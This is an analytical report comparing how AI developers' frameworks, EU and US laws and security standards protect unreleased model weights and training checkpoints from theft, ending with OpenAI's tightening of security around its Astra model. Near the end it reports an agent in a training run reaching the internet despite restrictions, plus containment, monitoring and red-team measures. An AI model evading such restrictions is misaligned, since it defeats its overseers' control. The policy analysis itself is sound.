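| Anthropic, version 3 | Nothing for existing protections; a roadmap for new ones | Existing protections continue; new ones have target dates |
| Google DeepMind, version 3.0 | A model approaches a Critical Capability Level | As it approaches the level |
| Meta | An assessment finds critical risk that Meta cannot mitigate | Before development continues |
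| Microsoft | An in-depth assessment finds a dangerous ability | After the assessment |
| Amazon | Tests demonstrate that a model has crossed a threshold | After the tests |
| xAI | Scores on set benchmarks | No firm moment |
| Nvidia | The model's risk category | Depends on the category |
| METR's template | A threshold that further training could reach | Before a model reaches it |

### OpenAI

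OpenAI's first framework, a test version from December 2023, promised security "appropriately tailored" to any model whose risk was high or critical before safeguards. OpenAI said this was to prevent "model exfiltration", meaning theft of the weights. Measuring risk before safeguards makes sense here, because safeguards do little to limit what a thief can do with stolen weights.

The current version, from April 2025, has two levels. A High model makes existing routes to severe harm significantly more dangerous, for example by helping novices create known biological weapons. A Critical model creates a new kind of threat, for example by breaking into many well-defended systems without human help. Severe harm means death or grave injury for thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

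Under the policy, weight security for High models has to start during development, earlier than safeguards against misuse. These models must have safeguards "before they are deployed and appropriate security controls as they are developed". In the policy's table of requirements, safeguards against misuse for biological and chemical risks have to meet the High standard "before external deployment", while the line on security controls has no such limit. The policy is commonly summarized as requiring protection for High models before deployment and for Critical models during development as well, but this is accurate only for safeguards against misuse.

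Security controls are OpenAI's only firm requirement for models with High ability in AI self-improvement. OpenAI defines this level as having the same effect as giving every researcher a highly capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. Such a model could be valuable to a rival long before launch, so applying the controls only at release would defeat much of their purpose.

Other passages are less clear. The appendix that lists the controls links them to "the deployment of models reaching High capability thresholds". OpenAI's announcement, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), mentions only the timing of safeguards. The most specific wording still supports security during development, but OpenAI does not say whether that begins at the first checkpoint, after the first worrying test result or in the last weeks before launch.

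When OpenAI must have protection in place depends on when it decides that a model is High. OpenAI runs automated tests on every covered model before deployment and says it also measures abilities during development. Its internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the results and makes recommendations, and the company's leadership makes the final decision. If the group first sees results shortly before launch, OpenAI will apply the controls for a High model after most of its checkpoints exist.

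Two provisions in OpenAI's framework could lead to earlier protection. OpenAI starts work on safeguards when a model "appears likely to cross a capability threshold", without waiting for a formal finding. If forecasts suggest a severe risk before release, the company "will select an appropriate checkpoint during development" for the framework to cover. Both provisions depend on OpenAI's own forecasts. The first commits the company only to starting the work, and the second leaves it unclear whether checkpoints saved before the chosen one are covered.

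If OpenAI has tested a model and found it below High, the framework ordinarily requires no additional measures for versions that OpenAI fine-tunes, compresses or distils from it, unless there is reason to suspect a significant gain in ability. The framework does not automatically require OpenAI to treat earlier checkpoints as High when the finished model turns out to be High, even though a thief who stole one might be able to finish training it.

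The rules for Critical models are stricter and apply to models that "have reached or are forecasted to reach" that level, regardless of OpenAI's plans for them. Including forecasts allows OpenAI to protect a training run before anyone has tested the dangerous ability. OpenAI must also halt further development until it has "specified safeguards and security controls" that would meet a Critical standard. Read literally, this halt ends once the safeguards and controls have been specified, but the general rule still requires sufficient safeguards during development.

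Version 2 contains no such standard, because OpenAI expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical. It had not done so by the time it could no longer rule out that level for Astra. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI had begun to strengthen the encryption and protection of weights while Astra was still in development. OpenAI promised on 18 August, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), to "evolve our Preparedness Framework" to cover both training and deployment. It does not appear to have published a new version by the end of November.

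OpenAI can also relax its requirements if another developer releases a comparably dangerous model without comparable safeguards. It must first confirm that this has happened, judge that relaxing them would not meaningfully increase overall risk, and announce the change. It must also keep its protection stronger than the other developer's. OpenAI could therefore reduce protection for a model still in training because of a rival's release.

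#### Controls for all unreleased weights

OpenAI wrote the Frontier Governance Framework to meet its obligations under California and European Union law. Under the heading "Protection of unreleased model weights", the framework lists encryption in storage and in transit, continuous monitoring, multifactor login, approval by more than one person, and detailed logs. Only authorised staff can reach unreleased weights through an interface, and the company limits how fast they can send requests.

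None of these controls depends on a capability test, so this list is the clearest OpenAI text on protecting an untested checkpoint. It covers parts of RAND's lower security levels, but OpenAI does not commit to meeting any full RAND level. OpenAI also says it allocates security resources according to risk, which allows it to protect some unreleased models much more strongly than others.

The document defines systemic risk to include risks from the "development, storage, use, or deployment" of a model, which seems to cover a stored checkpoint. But its risk assessments apply to models that OpenAI has deployed externally and, in some cases, to internal models that might get around oversight. An intermediate checkpoint could therefore have the general protections for unreleased weights without the assessment that would show it needs more. OpenAI says the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation"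 for its most serious risks, so the newer document does not replace the rules for High and Critical models.

#### Rules for each stage of development

OpenAI's later rules are more specific about stages, but they deal mainly with containing a running model. In August, the company began to require monitoring of all reinforcement learning and tests with tools for models at least as capable as Sol, an earlier OpenAI model. Because this trigger compares the new model with a known one, OpenAI can apply it before knowing whether the new model has crossed a danger threshold.

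In September, OpenAI published guidelines on containment, monitoring and alignment during training. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that they cover only reinforcement learning, so they do not apply to pretraining checkpoints. This gap matters little for containment, since a base model usually runs without tools, but it matters more for theft.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment. A model must pass a safety review before moving to the next stage. During research, OpenAI keeps frontier training off the live internet and runs workloads inside virtual machines on a closed network. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese summary of the post, staff can give a model wider access to the internet, Slack, code and internal systems once it enters internal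 deployment. OpenAI then relies more on the model's alignment, system-level controls and live monitoring.

The network restrictions apply during training, which gives containment a clear starting point. They also make theft harder by cutting off some routes out of the training cluster, but people authorized to handle the files could still misuse their access. OpenAI also evaluates models during the research stage, though a checkpoint that never leaves research would not go through the review that precedes internal use.

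An untested OpenAI checkpoint therefore gets the general controls for unreleased weights and whatever protection its training environment provides. The company's wording allows it to apply the High or Critical controls early, based on a forecast, but does not require it to presume that an untested checkpoint is High.

### Anthropic

In its first policy, from September 2023, Anthropic committed to halting development and deployment if its tests indicated that models could cross certain risk thresholds, according to City AM's *Anthropic ditches AI safety policy to keep up with OpenAI*. The policy also called for a sixfold safety buffer.

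Anthropic found the buffer difficult to establish. In October 2024 it acknowledged that it had not explicitly designed its tests in one field to provide the buffer, and that it could not confidently make this kind of prediction with its methods. It considered the risk minimal because models' abilities were improving smoothly at the time. Even so, the admission weakens any policy that relies on a forecast to get security in place before a model reaches a threshold.

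Version 2, published the same month, set out "Capability Thresholds" and the protections each one required. Anthropic's scale of protections is called AI Safety Levels (ASL). If a model reached certain thresholds, Anthropic had to adopt the ASL-3 Security Standard, the ASL-3 Deployment Standard, or both. The security standard covered theft of the weights, and the deployment standard covered misuse of the model.

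If a model crossed a threshold before the matching standard was ready, Anthropic could use interim measures. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* from this period also has a section headed "Restrict Deployment and Further Scaling". Anthropic's rule of pausing pretraining runs for equally capable models protected the next model well, but it did less for the model that had crossed the threshold, because Anthropic had already trained that model and saved its checkpoints.

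Anthropic tried to reduce that delay by planning ahead. In October 2024 it published a non-binding list of the ASL-3 security controls it intended to use, and said that many were already in place. The listed controls included research tools "without direct access to model weights", temporary permissions that needed another employee's approval, and fake weights as bait for intruders.

In May 2025, Anthropic narrowed the standard in version 2.2. It had previously excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state, but the new version excluded "both sophisticated insiders and state-compromised insiders". This change may have mattered more for unreleased checkpoints than for released models, because employees and contractors are the most likely to have access to a model before launch.

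#### What changed in version 3

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's framework removed the firm rule on stopping in February 2026. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic revises AI safety pledge as competition heats up*, Anthropic would no longer stop developing a dangerous model if a competitor had already released a comparable or better one. City AM gives a slightly different condition, that pauses no longer apply if Anthropic believes it has no lead over its competitors. On either account, the duty to protect a model before training it further now depends partly on what other companies have done.

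Anthropic argues that a pause by one developer does little good if others continue, especially without government rules that bind them all. This argument has some merit when the danger comes from abilities that are already widely available. It is weaker for theft, because even if several companies hold closed models with the same dangerous ability, each additional set of poorly protected weights gives thieves another target.

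thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, calls the new version "a plan of action, not a set of commitments". In an earlier post with the same main title, thezvi argues that Anthropic broke promises on which people had relied, though he credits the company for announcing the change openly. He also reports the opposing view of Holden Karnofsky, who supported the rewrite and considers the earlier strategy of specific commitments a mistake.

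However, some protections became stronger. On thezvi's reading, ASL-3 protections should continue to apply to all of Anthropic's models, and security must now cover insider threats, which reverses the narrowing of 2025. Anthropic also recommends that the whole industry protect against insiders up to and including the chief executive, and names RAND's SL4 as an industry security level. It is unclear how far Anthropic intends to follow these recommendations if its competitors do not.

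Version 3 is therefore better than version 2 for an untested checkpoint in one way and worse in another. If ASL-3 security covers all of Anthropic's models by default, a new run has that protection from the start, before any testing. But if the run produces something that needs more than ASL-3, version 3 no longer firmly requires training to stop until stronger security is ready.

Anthropic now introduces new protections through a Frontier Safety Roadmap, which sets goals with calendar dates. One goal in its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), on finding ways around its filters for biological and chemical weapons, had a target date of 1 January 2027 and was completed in October 2026. Dates help outsiders check whether the company is keeping to its plan, but they do not tie protection to a particular model. A model in training could therefore reach a dangerous level of capability months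 before the control it needs is due.

Three amendments followed version 3.0, and none restored the earlier duty to stop. In April, version 3.1 clarified that Anthropic can still pause development when the policy does not require it. Version 3.2 gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, power to request outside review of Anthropic's Risk Reports and to approve the reviewers. In May, version 3.3 revised the threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons and the procedure for reporting on individual models between the regular reports.

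Anthropic has since used its freedom to wait, delaying its newest model by six weeks in November to work on safeguards. Johnson (2026) reports in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* that chief executive Dario Amodei may extend the delay. Delaying a release keeps the model from customers, but it also lengthens the time the company must guard the unreleased weights.

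Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) also has sections on its coverage of unreleased models, the review that precedes internal deployment, and weight security. A saved copy of a model that staff never use for practical work could still fall outside that review, and version 3 does not set a separate deadline for securing it beyond ASL-3.

### Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework sets "Critical Capability Levels" for misuse, machine learning research and misalignment. These are levels at which a model may pose a heightened risk of severe harm "absent mitigation measures". The definition does not mention release, so a checkpoint can reach one of these levels during training. METR lists Google DeepMind among the companies that would strengthen weight security as a model approaches a threshold, and among those that set conditions for halting development.

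In practice, the company may again find out too late that a model needs stronger protection. If the company tested only at the end of a run, a model could cross a level halfway through and keep the weaker protection until the run finished.

In a 2025 paper, Google DeepMind said that a model should in principle be protected at every stage, but that post-trained weights are the most likely immediate target. Prioritizing those weights is sensible against most thieves, but less reassuring against a state or rival developer that could finish training a raw checkpoint itself.

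Google DeepMind's definitions of its levels add to the problem. The first level for biological, chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons is about help given to "low to medium resourced actors". Such actors would get little from a raw checkpoint, so a test based on them might find no serious danger. But a better-resourced thief could finish training the model and pass it on. To judge whether an untested checkpoint has reached the level, Google DeepMind would have to consider what a thief could turn it into as well as what it can do now.

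### Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and Nvidia

All 12 policies in METR's comparison except Naver's include weight security, but only eight set conditions for halting development. Amazon and xAI have conditions for halting deployment but not development, so their policies are weaker when a dangerous model exists but has not yet been released.

Meta's policy applies during training. Meta commits to "stop development" and apply the required measures if an assessment finds that a model has reached the critical risk threshold and Meta cannot mitigate the risk. Its thresholds depend on whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario. A checkpoint no more capable than the best open-weight models would probably not qualify, because an attacker could already use those models. A more capable checkpoint might qualify, but Meta's commitment does not take effect until the checkpoint has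 been assessed.

Microsoft uses an in-depth assessment to rate a dangerous ability as low, medium, high or critical, and chooses protections accordingly. One of its definitions works poorly for checkpoints. A model can rate as low for weapons of mass destruction if it "does not respond to queries" about developing and delivering an attack. A released model might meet that description because it refuses, and a raw base model because it does not reliably answer questions, but neither would stop a capable thief. Microsoft also commits to drawing out a model's full abilities in its tests, which should catch the problem if testers do this for checkpoints. Until they do, the rating is a poor guide to what a stolen copy could do.

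Amazon applies safeguards "when evaluations demonstrate" that a model has crossed a critical threshold. This wording does not require safeguards for a checkpoint with ambiguous test results, though a developer that acts when it cannot rule out a danger would protect one. An untested checkpoint would keep its existing protection, because no evaluation has shown that it crossed the threshold.

xAI relies more on benchmark scores than most of the others, and describes "thresholds, metrics, and procedures that xAI may utilize". The word "may" leaves the company a good deal of discretion. Because benchmarks understate unfinished checkpoints, a copy could also score safely below xAI's limit even though a thief could raise it above the limit.

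Nvidia assigns risk categories according to a model's capabilities, intended use and degree of autonomy. Nvidia can assess the capabilities of any copy of a model, but intended use is a difficult criterion to apply to an intermediate checkpoint. It may describe the product Nvidia plans to release, while a thief can use the checkpoint for anything. METR lists both weight security and conditions for halting development in Nvidia's policy, so Nvidia could protect such a checkpoint, but only if it assessed what others might do with it.

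### METR's template for less advanced developers

METR's template is an example policy for developers whose models are behind the frontier. It binds only companies that adopt it, but it shows how a policy could set a clear deadline. Under the template, the developer must achieve the security required for each dangerous ability "before we develop a model that reaches the threshold". Safety measures for users can come later, before internal or external deployment.

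Under the template, the developer first runs cheap tests of general ability and of skills related to weapons, hacking and AI research. The thresholds on these tests are deliberately low. Once a model reaches any of them, the developer starts more thorough testing and has to plan its security around what the next round of training might produce.

Before training its leading model further, the developer writes a "pre-scaleup safety case", an argument, based on test results and trends from earlier models, that the next round of training will not cross a dangerous threshold without the necessary protection. An outside organisation must approve the case, and the developer may not train the model beyond the point it allows. The developer therefore needs evidence about a future checkpoint before it can test it, whereas under Amazon's rule the evidence comes afterwards.

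The developer must also halt frontier development if it cannot confirm within four weeks of starting the thorough tests that its security matches the model's abilities. If those tests start on day 30 of a run and the model would reach the threshold on day 62, the halt comes on day 58, four days before the threshold. If the tests start on day 15 and the model reaches the threshold on day 40, the halt comes on day 43, three days too late. The safety case then has to prevent this gap, because the four-week limit alone would not.

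The required security varies with the danger. If a model could help with chemical or biological weapons, the developer must be able to stop most cybercrime groups and insiders (roughly RAND's SL3). If it could automate AI research, the developer must resist even the top-priority operations of state hackers (SL5). RAND considered SL5 out of reach in 2024. A developer that adopted the rule and could not meet SL5 would have to stop before training a model that could automate AI research.

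The rule for cyberattacks is much looser. Before training more capable models or deploying one widely, the developer studies whether the model could cause catastrophic harm out of proportion to its benefits for defence. If it could, the developer only has to "consider adopting" requirements for weight security or safer deployment. The developer could therefore finish the study, decide against stronger security and continue training.

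The template's early deadline also depends on how well the developer forecasts dangerous abilities. To address this, METR treats an ability as present when the developer cannot produce reasonably strong evidence against it. This covers an untested checkpoint better than any of the company policies, but the developer still has to set the thresholds the template leaves blank and decide how much evidence is enough. METR warns that the rules for more dangerous models may be inadequate for companies at the frontier.

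## What do laws and security standards require for unreleased weights?

Most developers' frameworks tie protection to dangerous abilities, which a developer can measure only once a model exists. Lawmakers have mostly used computing power instead, because a developer knows roughly how much a training run will use before it starts. In the European Union, a binding duty to secure the model takes effect within days of the start of a large run. California requires developers to publish how they secure unreleased weights and to follow what they publish. Neither specifies how secure a checkpoint must be.

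The hypothetical run from the last section, with 120 days of pretraining, a model that is dangerous to lose from day 96 and a release on day 240, makes the rules easier to compare. Suppose also that pretraining uses 5 × 10²⁶ arithmetic operations at a steady rate. The day on which the run passes a legal threshold is then:

day = 120 × threshold / total operations

The run passes 10²⁵ operations, the EU's threshold, on day 2.4. It passes 10²⁶, the usual American threshold, on day 24.

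### When the EU's duty begins

The EU's AI Act has extra rules for "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", a category meant for the most capable models of their day. Article 55 requires their providers to ensure adequate cybersecurity for the models and their physical infrastructure. The Act's preamble adds that this protection should, "if appropriate", last for the model's whole lifecycle.

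According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model's lifecycle begins at the start of the large pretraining run. Later changes by the same developer, before or after launch, do not create a new model. A developer therefore cannot treat an intermediate checkpoint as a separate model with lighter duties. Small experimental runs before the main run fall outside the lifecycle.

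The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk once its training has used more than 10²⁵ operations. In the example, the developer would have to comply from day 2.4, long before anyone could test the model for dangerous abilities. The guidelines also tell developers to estimate a run's total compute before it starts and, if the estimate is above the threshold, to notify the Commission within two weeks. The Commission could therefore know about a model before the first checkpoint exists. But the notification mainly has to contain the compute estimate and the method behind it, so the Commission may learn nothing from it about how the developer will protect the weights.

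A developer can argue that its model does not pose systemic risk, and may use forecast benchmark scores to support the argument. It must supply the evidence, and its duties continue while the Commission decides. The Commission will not exempt a model because of planned safeguards, since a model that needs safeguards still poses the risk. These rules come close to a "cannot rule out" standard that applies from the first week of training.

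It is unclear whether the Act covers unreleased weights, because it regulates models that reach the EU market. It defines a provider as someone who develops a model and places it on the market, and its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models "used for research, development or prototyping activities" before they are placed on the market. Read literally, these definitions could exclude every checkpoint of an unreleased model. The Commission clearly reads the Act differently, since it expects notification before training. But its guidelines do not bind developers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

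It is even less clear whether the duty covers a model that its developer never sells. The Commission counts internal use as placing a model on the market if the use is essential to a product or service for others, or affects the rights of people in the EU. A model that writes code for a company's commercial products might therefore qualify, while one that only helps researchers design the next model might not, even if it is the company's most valuable model. The duty is clearest for a checkpoint that will become a product in the EU, and weakest for a model that the developer intends to use only internally.

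### What the EU's code of practice adds

The requirement for "adequate" cybersecurity is vague, but developers can use the EU's code of practice to show that they meet it. According to a summary by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, signatories protect their models "along the entire lifecycle" against theft and unauthorised access or release. Each signatory names the attackers it intends to stop in a security goal and adopts measures to meet that goal. These include measures from an appendix that covers unreleased weights, interfaces to them and insiders separately.

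Under the code, a developer's security goal should cover insiders and outside attackers who do not work for a state. The developer decides which other attackers to expect, based on what its models can do now and will probably be able to do. A developer could therefore sign the code without promising to stop a leading state's hackers, even though states are among the few attackers able to finish training a raw checkpoint.

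An earlier version of METR's example framework for developers required security for unreleased weights to meet at least RAND's SL3. The August 2025 version instead requires "robust" measures designed with particular attackers in mind (METR, 2025). Both versions include encrypting the weights and limiting unmonitored internal access. The change gives developers more freedom to choose their controls, but it makes it harder for an outsider to say that a given checkpoint has too little protection.

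The code also lets signatories introduce security measures in stages as a model becomes more capable, so the duty to secure it can begin when training starts, with the strongest controls added later. It exempts any model that is less capable than one whose weights anyone can download.

In the example, that exemption would end early in training. Open-weight models trail the closed frontier by about four months, and in the first weeks of training the release is still more than seven months away. The exemption would therefore end once the checkpoint matched a finished frontier model from about 11 months before its own release. With compute growing fivefold a year, that would happen around day 28. If better methods add another factor of three a year, it would happen around day 9. Because a raw checkpoint scores below a finished model trained with the same compute, a developer that relied on plain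 test scores could claim the exemption for much longer.

The duty ends only when the developer publishes the weights or securely deletes them. It continues after a training run finishes or a product launches, so it covers old checkpoints left in storage. In these rules, "unreleased weights" therefore also includes the weights of models that customers already use through an interface but whose weights haven't been published.

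The code's *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) also states that, in uncertain cases, appropriate protection will often mean at least the state of the art, unless a developer can conclusively rule out systemic risk with less advanced measures. A developer could rarely do that for an untested checkpoint. The code is voluntary, however, and a developer can decline to sign it and show compliance with the Act in another way.

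### What American state laws make developers do

California's SB 53 applies its main duties to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations. A developer comes under the law when it begins training a model that it intends to take past that threshold, so the law can apply before the run reaches it.

The law requires these companies to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025), the framework must describe how the developer secures unreleased weights from "unauthorized modification or transfer" by people inside or outside the company. Covering modification is useful because tampering with a checkpoint during training could affect every later version. The framework must also describe how the developer assesses risks and safeguards when it decides to deploy a model or use it extensively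 inside the company.

As written, California's law mostly requires large developers to publish a framework, but it also gives that framework some legal force. According to an analysis for the California Legislature, a large developer must "write, implement, comply with" and publish its framework, and the state's attorney general enforces the law. OpenAI's framework promises encryption for unreleased weights, so if the company kept a frontier checkpoint on an unencrypted drive, it would risk breaking the law as well as its own policy.

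The state does not decide how good the practices have to be, though. A developer that promised only basic controls and applied them faithfully would be legally safer than one that promised SL4 and fell short. This gives companies a reason to promise less or write vaguely, which may partly explain why OpenAI does not commit to a full RAND level.

California's reporting rules are poorly suited to the theft of weights. *California SB 53* (2025) counts unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or their removal, as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or bodily injury. If a thief copied a checkpoint on day 60 and spent months finishing it, the theft would not be reportable at the time. By the time anyone was hurt, the developer might have no way to connect the injury to the theft. Signatories to the EU's code report the theft of weights as a serious incident within days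 of learning of it, whether or not anyone has been hurt.

California's law is stricter than the EU's code on another point. Its definition of catastrophic risk excludes some harmful information if people can already find it in a source "other than a foundation model". A developer therefore cannot dismiss what a checkpoint might reveal simply because an open-weight model would reveal it too.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. As amended, it closely follows California's approach, so developers again write the security practices they must follow. They must report safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. Faster reporting would help other companies defend themselves after an attack, but it doesn't set how strong security must be during training. Illinois also has an AI safety law, SB 315. If Mackenzie Arnold is right that none of the three states'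 laws covers an incident like the Hugging Face attack, state officials could also remain unaware of serious failures earlier in development.

### The export rule that waited for a number

The US government briefly planned to control model weights directly. In January 2025, the Department of Commerce issued the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, which mostly concerned advanced chips. It also required licences to send the weights of the most advanced closed models abroad, according to GAO, the audit office of the US Congress. The rule used the same threshold as California later did, 10²⁶ operations, but it counted those already used to train the model.

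This made little difference for a very large run, which would have passed the threshold on day 24 in the example. For a run only slightly above the threshold, the gap would have covered most of training. A 120-day run of 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations passes 10²⁶ on day 100. If its model became dangerous to lose on day 96, the developer would have had four days to send a dangerous copy abroad without needing a licence under this rule. It could also have sent any earlier copy, and a recipient with enough computing power could have finished training it.

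Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, a trade law firm, reports that the rule also exempted open-weight models and any closed model less powerful than the best open-weight model, even if it was trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Companies based in the United States and some allied countries could also export closed weights to most places without an individual licence. The rule set security conditions for storing weights outside the United States, but as an export control, it did little to protect a checkpoint that stayed in an American data centre from theft.

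The Commerce Department never enforced the AI Diffusion Rule. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, it announced that it would rescind and replace the rule. Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* reports that a senior official told enforcement staff to ignore it. Neither step formally repealed the rule, and the law firm Pillsbury said companies were left to make their own "risk-based decisions" about compliance. In February 2026, the department sent a final rule to the White House for review, apparently to rescind parts of the old one. It withdrew the new rule on 13 March, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026).

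Three months later, Commerce showed that it could restrict a model without any general threshold. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic in a letter of 12 June that it needed a licence to give foreign nationals anywhere in the world access to its Mythos and Fable models. The Straits Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* notes that he gave no reason but cited existing export laws. Anthropic shut off both models that day. The restrictions also covered Anthropic's foreign employees, according to *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026). Commerce lifted the restrictions on 30 June.

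The dispute was about users getting round the safeguards on a released model, so it is weak evidence of how the government would treat a checkpoint. But an order with the same wording could do more damage to a training run in progress, because frontier developers employ many foreign engineers, who would have to leave the run at once. The order would not stop an American insider or a hacker. Such an order can cut off access quickly in an emergency, but only if officials know the model exists and are worried about it.

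### The SL5 Standard and NIST's guidance

The most detailed text on protecting weights is voluntary. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues' *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) is a first draft of what RAND's highest security level would require in practice. They wrote it for the task force that Thiergart co-leads, with contributions from security staff at frontier developers. They consider attackers comparable to 1,000 experts working for years with a state's resources and a budget of up to $1 billion.

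The strictest controls apply to "covered models", which are frontier models that pass the developer's own capability thresholds. Their weights stay in a Weight Enclave, an isolated section of an already isolated network, housed in a single building. Only tested and signed code can run there, and hardware limits how much data can leave. Training, fine-tuning and any other work that needs direct access to the weights take place inside the enclave. Lower-risk models can run outside it.

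The draft also has five "sensitivity levels", which rank jobs rather than checkpoints. Every position in the company gets a level, from ordinary corporate access at SenL-1 to custody of the weights at SenL-5, and the level determines how thoroughly the developer vets and monitors whoever holds the position. An engineer with direct access to a checkpoint might need SenL-5 clearance, but only if the checkpoint belongs to a covered model.

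The draft has no separate rule for intermediate checkpoints, so it is unclear whether it covers them. On a narrow reading, a half-trained model that has not passed the threshold is not yet covered. There is a good argument for a broader reading. Thiergart and colleagues also want to protect research and software that could help an adversary develop comparable capabilities, and a half-trained copy of a covered model would help a well-equipped adversary more than most research papers would. Even so, a developer could follow the draft's definition of a covered model exactly and still leave early checkpoints outside the enclave.

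Waiting for the threshold would be impractical in any case. The task force's target is that in 2028 or 2029, after years of preparation, developers will be able to switch on SL5 within six months of deciding to. Pretraining in the example takes less time than that. To have SL5 in place by day 96, the developer would have to decide about 84 days before the run began. If it decided on day 96, SL5 would be in place around day 276, more than a month after release.

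Some of the preparation takes much longer than six months. The chips in an enclave need security features that manufacturers have to design in from the beginning, and the building needs shielding against stray radio signals. If a developer moved a run into an enclave halfway through, it would also have to find and remove every checkpoint it had saved outside. If a developer expects a model to need SL5, the only workable plan is to train it in the enclave from the first day.

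Thiergart and colleagues built their SL5 draft on a general catalogue of security controls from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's standards agency. One of these controls requires an organisation to "prevent the exfiltration of information" and to test whether it can do so. The control covers any information on a protected system, so a developer that applies it to its training cluster protects every checkpoint there without classifying any of them. But NIST lets the organisation decide how often to test, and the basic control requires nothing as strong as the draft's hardware limit on outgoing data.

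NIST has also drafted guidance on the misuse of AI models, which treats theft of the weights as a separate risk. It encourages developers to estimate a planned model's dangerous abilities before building it, and to match their protection against theft to that estimate. Estimating this early is better than waiting to test at the end of training, but the guidance is voluntary, and it depends on forecasts that are least reliable for the most important abilities.

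### One half-finished run under each rule

On day 60 of the example, training the checkpoint has used 2.5 × 10²⁶ operations. Nobody outside the company has seen it, and its theft would not become dangerous for another 36 days.

| Rule | What triggers it | When it starts in the example | Does it cover the day-60 copy? | What the developer must do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10²⁵ operations used | Day 2.4 | Yes, on the Commission's reading, if the model is meant for the EU market | Provide adequate cybersecurity |
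| EU code of practice | The same, unless a downloadable model is more capable | About day 9 to day 28, or later on raw test scores | Probably | Meet a security goal it has set itself |
| California's SB 53 | A plan to use more than 10²⁶ operations | Day 0 | Yes | Follow the practices it has published |
| 2025 export rule | More than 10²⁶ operations used, with an exemption for models weaker than the best open one | Day 24 at the earliest | Probably | Get a licence for some exports (never enforced) |
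| SL5 Standard | The developer's own capability threshold | Day 96, if the threshold matches the danger | Not unless the developer decides early | Keep the weights in an isolated enclave |

The rules based on compute take effect well before the danger begins, while the one based on capability takes effect when the danger begins at the earliest. A rule that took effect at release would not cover the copy for another 180 days.

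Compute is also a flawed trigger because it does not measure danger. The EU's threshold covers some models far weaker than the frontier, and more of them each year as chips get cheaper. A compute threshold can also miss a capable model that was trained efficiently. If better methods cut the compute needed for a given ability by a factor of three each year, a model that took 2 × 10²⁶ operations one year would take about 7 × 10²⁵ the next. The second model would be just as dangerous to lose, but it would fall below both American thresholds. It would still be above the EU's, which the Commission can adjust as methods improve.

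## What happened when developers tightened security during development?

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI tightened security around GPT-6 Astra before the model was finished. Its posts are probably the most detailed public record of such a change. The company stopped work several times between July and October, for different reasons, and announced stronger protection for the weights along with many measures that had little to do with theft. Anthropic had strengthened its weight security a year earlier without announcing a pause in training.

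### Astra from the first warning to release

OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that tests over a few days in early August showed a large advance in Astra's ability to write software and find security flaws. On 6 August, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level for cyberattacks, and it announced this the next day. It had rated GPT-5.6 Sol one level lower, at High.

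OpenAI paused all internal work with Astra that did not meet new security requirements. These included isolated test environments, limits on network and tool access, extra monitoring, and "enhanced model weight protections and encryption". When it announced the controls, OpenAI wrote that it was still implementing them. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that development would be slower until the right safeguards were in place, as OpenAI's framework required.

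On 18 August, OpenAI reported that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and that its largest planned run was still on hold. Smaller runs and tests continued. Eleven days after the decision on Astra, a "significant number" of workloads still could not restart because they had not moved to environments that met the new standard. OpenAI moved safety and alignment research first, so other work waited longer. It reported "great cost and delays to frontier research" but gave no financial figure.

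The large run restarted on 28 August. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the run was for future versions of the model, and OpenAI was still holding back some smaller experimental runs on 1 September. That day, the company designated Astra as Critical, its first model to reach that level. In expert-led tests, Astra had found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and built a working attack from them, and had gained full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user account. OpenAI judged that its safeguards were now good enough for release, and it released Astra in early September.

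OpenAI began to tighten security 25 days before it was confident that Astra was Critical. If it had waited until it was confident, it would have tightened security only days before launch. It could also have started sooner, since it had treated its models as High in cybersecurity since February and knew that their ability in this area was rising. In June 2025, OpenAI had announced extra security controls for biology while its models were still approaching the High level, but with Astra it was still putting controls in place after the worrying results had arrived.

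### The September pause

OpenAI stopped training again three weeks after the designation. On 20 September, an agent in a training run reached the internet despite restrictions meant to prevent it. According to the company's report, quoted in *OpenAI takes big step after agent bypasses internet restrictions* (2026), OpenAI ended the affected run, then paused all other training, evaluation and tool use by its most capable models. The pause was to last until the company had confirmed that the gap was closed and tested the system further.

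OpenAI also decided not to resume training the model involved. Unlike a pause, which lets a run continue from its last checkpoint, abandoning a run loses most of the work unless the developer can reuse an earlier copy. OpenAI did not publish how much computing the run had used.

OpenAI paused reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models over security concerns and resumed both 11 days later, on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents attack its research environment, and they found previously unknown software flaws and badly configured services. The company fixed these and tightened its network restrictions.

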